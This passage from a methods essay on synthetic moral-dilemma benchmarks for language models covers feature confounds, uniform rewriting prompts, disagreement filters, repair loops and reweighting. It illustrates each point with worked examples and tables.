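That file is better evidence than IntrospectBench's record, because the template already contains the feature before a model rewrites the text. The rewrite could still blur the feature. Yang and colleagues checked that the vocabulary of their scenes matched the intended moral themes, but this wouldn't reveal whether rewriting had turned a harm from a side effect into a means. That distinction probably survived, because the log odds that LLaMA-3.2-90B would act on a text dilemma were 0.42 lower when the harm was a means.

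The benchmark has 84,240 samples, but 85% of them vary one characteristic at a time, such as age or profession, within the same 23 dilemmas. Another 12% are versions of the trolley problem. More samples of the same 23 dilemmas can't show how much an effect varies from one dilemma to another. The part that varies numbers uses nine dilemmas in eight versions each, with seven ratios from 1:10 to 10:1 and five samples per configuration. Covering every combination would take 9 × 8 × 7 × 5 = 2,520 samples, but this part has 2,105, so anyone reusing it should check which combinations are missing.

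### Profiles that make no coherent story

Crossing features produces some impossible profiles, such as a fatal harm that someone can repair. Others seem nonsensical but are possible. For example, a doctor who holds down her unwilling brother's arm and takes his blood to save a stranger inflicts a minor, repairable harm on a relative, by bodily force, as a means and against a professional duty.

Bansak and Jenke (2025), in *Odd Profiles in Conjoint Experimental Designs*, make a similar distinction. They call a medical doctor with only a high school education "nonsensical", and a Democrat who strongly opposes abortion rights merely "incongruent". They tracked people's eye movements as they chose between pairs of profiles, and found that odd combinations had little effect on attention or choices. They advise researchers to decide which combinations to exclude on substantive and statistical grounds.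 By contrast, Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig (2009), in *Complexity, Learning Effects and Plausibility of Vignettes in the Factorial Survey Design*, found that implausible cases led people to consider fewer aspects of a description, so its features had less influence on their judgments.

The older result is probably safer to rely on for dilemmas. Bansak and Jenke's data suggest that people mostly weighed each attribute separately, which is easy when a profile is a table, but a reader has to make sense of a story as a whole. A model writing a story also has to make its features fit together. If the prompt specifies a death that someone can reverse, the model may write a cardiac arrest followed by a successful resuscitation, so the harm is no longer fatal.

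Researchers should therefore exclude impossible profiles before generation and publish the list. For odd profiles, they can request several attempts and exclude a profile only if none of the stories fits it. Excluding profiles freely is a problem because each exclusion can strengthen the association between features. Suppose a set has equal numbers of minor, serious and fatal harms, and half of the minor harms and half of the serious ones are permanent. The fatal harms are all permanent, which alone raises Cramér's V between stakes and reversibility to 0.5. A researcher can still measure the effect of permanence by comparing only the nonfatal dilemmas, where V is 0.

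### When one instruction covers every dilemma

A prompt can undo a careful mix of features if it requires the same complications in every dilemma. The rewriting prompt for *MoReBench* always required conflicting loyalties, legal risks, time pressure and incomplete information, and it stated three times that the choice should be very difficult.

Two of the rewritten scenarios show the effect. In one, a climber on a Himalayan expedition has early signs of altitude sickness. The leader has only minutes to decide whether to push on, doesn't know how fast the climber will get worse, and could lose years of grant funding by turning back. In the other, an AI gives chess students hints during practice. Even this scenario has a divided community, a championship in two weeks and a risk of "legal scrutiny".

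The prompt applied to only part of the benchmark. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) draws on 200 of its advice dilemmas, all originally from *DailyDilemmas*. Half are short (median 353 characters), and half, presumably the rewrites, are long (median 1,611).

Mixing short and long dilemmas can create an association between features that were unrelated. Suppose that 40% of the short dilemmas have serious stakes and 30% have an uncertain outcome, independently of each other. If every long dilemma has both features and half the set is long, then 70% of the full set has serious stakes, 65% has an uncertain outcome, and 56% has both. If the features were independent, about 46% would have both. Cramér's V rises from 0 among the short dilemmas to 0.48 in the full set. Both features would also be associated with length, so a model that answered long prompts more cautiously would seem to respond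 to stakes.

*MoReBench* scores how well models reason, so it makes sense for its dilemmas to contain plenty to reason about. This becomes a problem when someone uses the same dilemmas to rank values. The prompt is not unusual. The one in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) tells the model to give each dilemma several stakeholders with conflicting interests and several constraints, such as laws, deadlines and loyalties.

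A better prompt would name only the complications that a particular profile requires and state which features must stay unchanged. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) describes Simula, a system that lets users set the share of prompts that become more complex. A researcher generating dilemmas could set that share separately at each level of stakes, so that some low-stakes dilemmas are complicated and some high-stakes ones are simple.

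### What a disagreement filter removes

After generation, Naphade and colleagues kept only controversial dilemmas. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi-K2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each estimated five times how likely they were to choose each option, and the researchers averaged each model's estimates. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when all three models give the same probabilities and grows as they move apart. A dilemma stayed in the set if its divergence was above 0.2. These examples use natural logarithms:

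| Three models' probabilities of option A | Divergence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | removed |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.13 | removed |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.25 | kept |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | kept |

Surprisingly, the filter removes the first row. Each of the three models is evenly split between the options, so their answers match and the dilemma counts as uncontroversial. The filter selects dilemmas on which these models disagree with each other, and those aren't necessarily the hardest ones.

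The filter removed 74% of the 750 dilemmas, leaving 196, so it could have changed the mix a great deal. Naphade and colleagues stored each dilemma's levels on the four axes, which makes them easy to count, but they don't report the counts. Even if the filter removed every kind of dilemma at the same rate, only about eight would remain for each pairing of a relationship with a complication.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows how to report such a change. The researchers removed 1,161 of 8,800 questions because two experts disagreed about responsibility or blame, then compared the mix before and after. For one part of the set, they give these figures:

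| Scenarios | Before | After | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 3,840 (71.9%) | 3,488 (73.0%) | 9% |
| Vicarious blame | 640 (12.0%) | 541 (11.3%) | 15% |
| Chain of command | 864 (16.2%) | 747 (15.7%) | 14% |

The share of each question type barely changed, although the filter removed questions about vicarious blame at a much higher rate than general ones. With a filter as strict as the one for IntrospectBench, a similar difference in removal rates could greatly change the mix of questions. The frequencies of the judgment labels changed, and the researchers point out that the remaining questions represent only cases on which the experts agreed.

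One way to protect the mix is to filter within each combination of features instead of applying a single threshold to the whole set. IntrospectBench had 30 dilemmas for each of the 25 pairings of relationship and complication. Keeping the eight most controversial from each pairing would leave 200 dilemmas with both axes still balanced, though some would divide the models less than those a single threshold would keep.

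Quotas can't correct the bias that comes from selecting dilemmas by how models answer them. Suppose that making the offender a brother often leads all three models to answer that one should keep quiet. The filter would remove those dilemmas and keep the ones where their answers still differ, so a researcher using the filtered set would underestimate the effect of family. The unfiltered set, or a random sample of it, is better for measuring a feature's effect.

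Filters are suitable when the goal is to find scenarios that models disagree on. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wanted scenarios that expose gaps in model specifications, and found 43,960 that strongly divided their 12 models. Which scenarios are selected depends on which models are used as judges. In their set, 20,790 scenarios strongly divided the Claude models and 26,295 divided the OpenAI models.

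The choice of judges also matters when the same models are later tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the IntrospectBench dilemmas, helped to filter them and was then tested on them. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) warns that such models may have an advantage. It checked for this by comparing Claude Sonnet 4, the only model used for both filtering and testing, with other Claude models. Filtering can also put a model at a disadvantage. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) reviews work on sets from which researchers had removed the examples that were easy for a chosen model. The ranking of the tested models depended on which model was the filter, and a model ranked lower when the filter was its own earlier version.

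### A repair loop

Prompts and filters both change the mix in ways that are hard to predict, so researchers have to measure it more than once. A practical procedure has seven steps:

1. Specify the target share of each level and of the most important combinations, then assign a profile to every dilemma.
2. Generate the dilemmas from those profiles.
3. Relabel them blind, using people or a different model that can't see the assigned profiles.
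4. Compare the intended levels with the observed ones.
5. Write new dilemmas for the levels and combinations that fall short.
6. Filter out incoherent stories and near-duplicates.
7. Measure the mix again, and return to the fifth step if filtering has opened new gaps.

Suppose a researcher requests 100 dilemmas in which the harm is a means and 100 in which it is a side effect, a distinction that GPT-4 often got wrong when it wrote OffTheRails. Blind labeling gives these results:

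| Requested | Labeled "means" | Labeled "side effect" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 "means" | 60 | 40 |
| 100 "side effect" | 5 | 95 |

The set has 65 dilemmas with harm as a means, so it needs 35 more. Since only 60% of requests for such dilemmas succeed, the researcher should make about 58 new requests. The researcher should also check which relationships the failed requests involve. If most involve relatives, spreading the new requests evenly over all relationships would bring the total to 100 but leave too few dilemmas in which someone uses a relative as a means.

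Wang and colleagues similarly measured their travel requests after each attempt to repair them, which let them see what the repair had damaged as well as what it had fixed. After swapping keywords left many requests with mismatched text, they had a data-generation tool from NVIDIA write new ones. They later gave the tool a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini.

Repeated rounds of the loop add dilemmas that the labeler accepts, including those it labels wrongly, and the share of wrongly accepted dilemmas is highest for the levels that are hardest to write. Suppose a labeler recognizes 90% of the dilemmas that have a feature and wrongly accepts 10% of those that don't. If 60 of 100 generated dilemmas have the feature, the labeler accepts 54 of them and four of the others. If only ten have it, the labeler accepts nine of them and nine of the others, so half of the new dilemmas lack the feature they were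 supposed to add. People should therefore read a fresh sample from each difficult level after the last round, even if the labeler did well on the set as a whole.

### Reweighting or writing more

Weighting is much cheaper than another round of writing, and for a small imbalance it is good enough. If 200 dilemmas are split 120 to 80 between two levels, weighting them to an even mix leaves an effective sample of 192. For a split of 180 to 20, it leaves only 72, a loss of nearly two-thirds. New dilemmas at the rare level recover the loss quickly:

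| Rare dilemmas added | Total | Effective sample for an even mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 | 72 |
| 30 | 230 | 157 |
| 80 | 280 | 257 |
| 160 | 360 | 360 |

The first 30 new dilemmas more than double the effective sample size, so a researcher with a small budget should write those and use weights to correct the remaining imbalance. Weighting alone makes sense when nobody can collect more answers, for instance because the company has withdrawn the model.

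Adding dilemmas can introduce a new confound. If one model wrote the original set and a newer one writes the additions, most dilemmas at the rare level will come from a different model than those at the common level. Any difference in style, length or emotional tone could then look like an effect of the feature. To check for this, the researcher can have the newer model write some common-level dilemmas too, and compare the answers to these with the answers to the original common-level ones.
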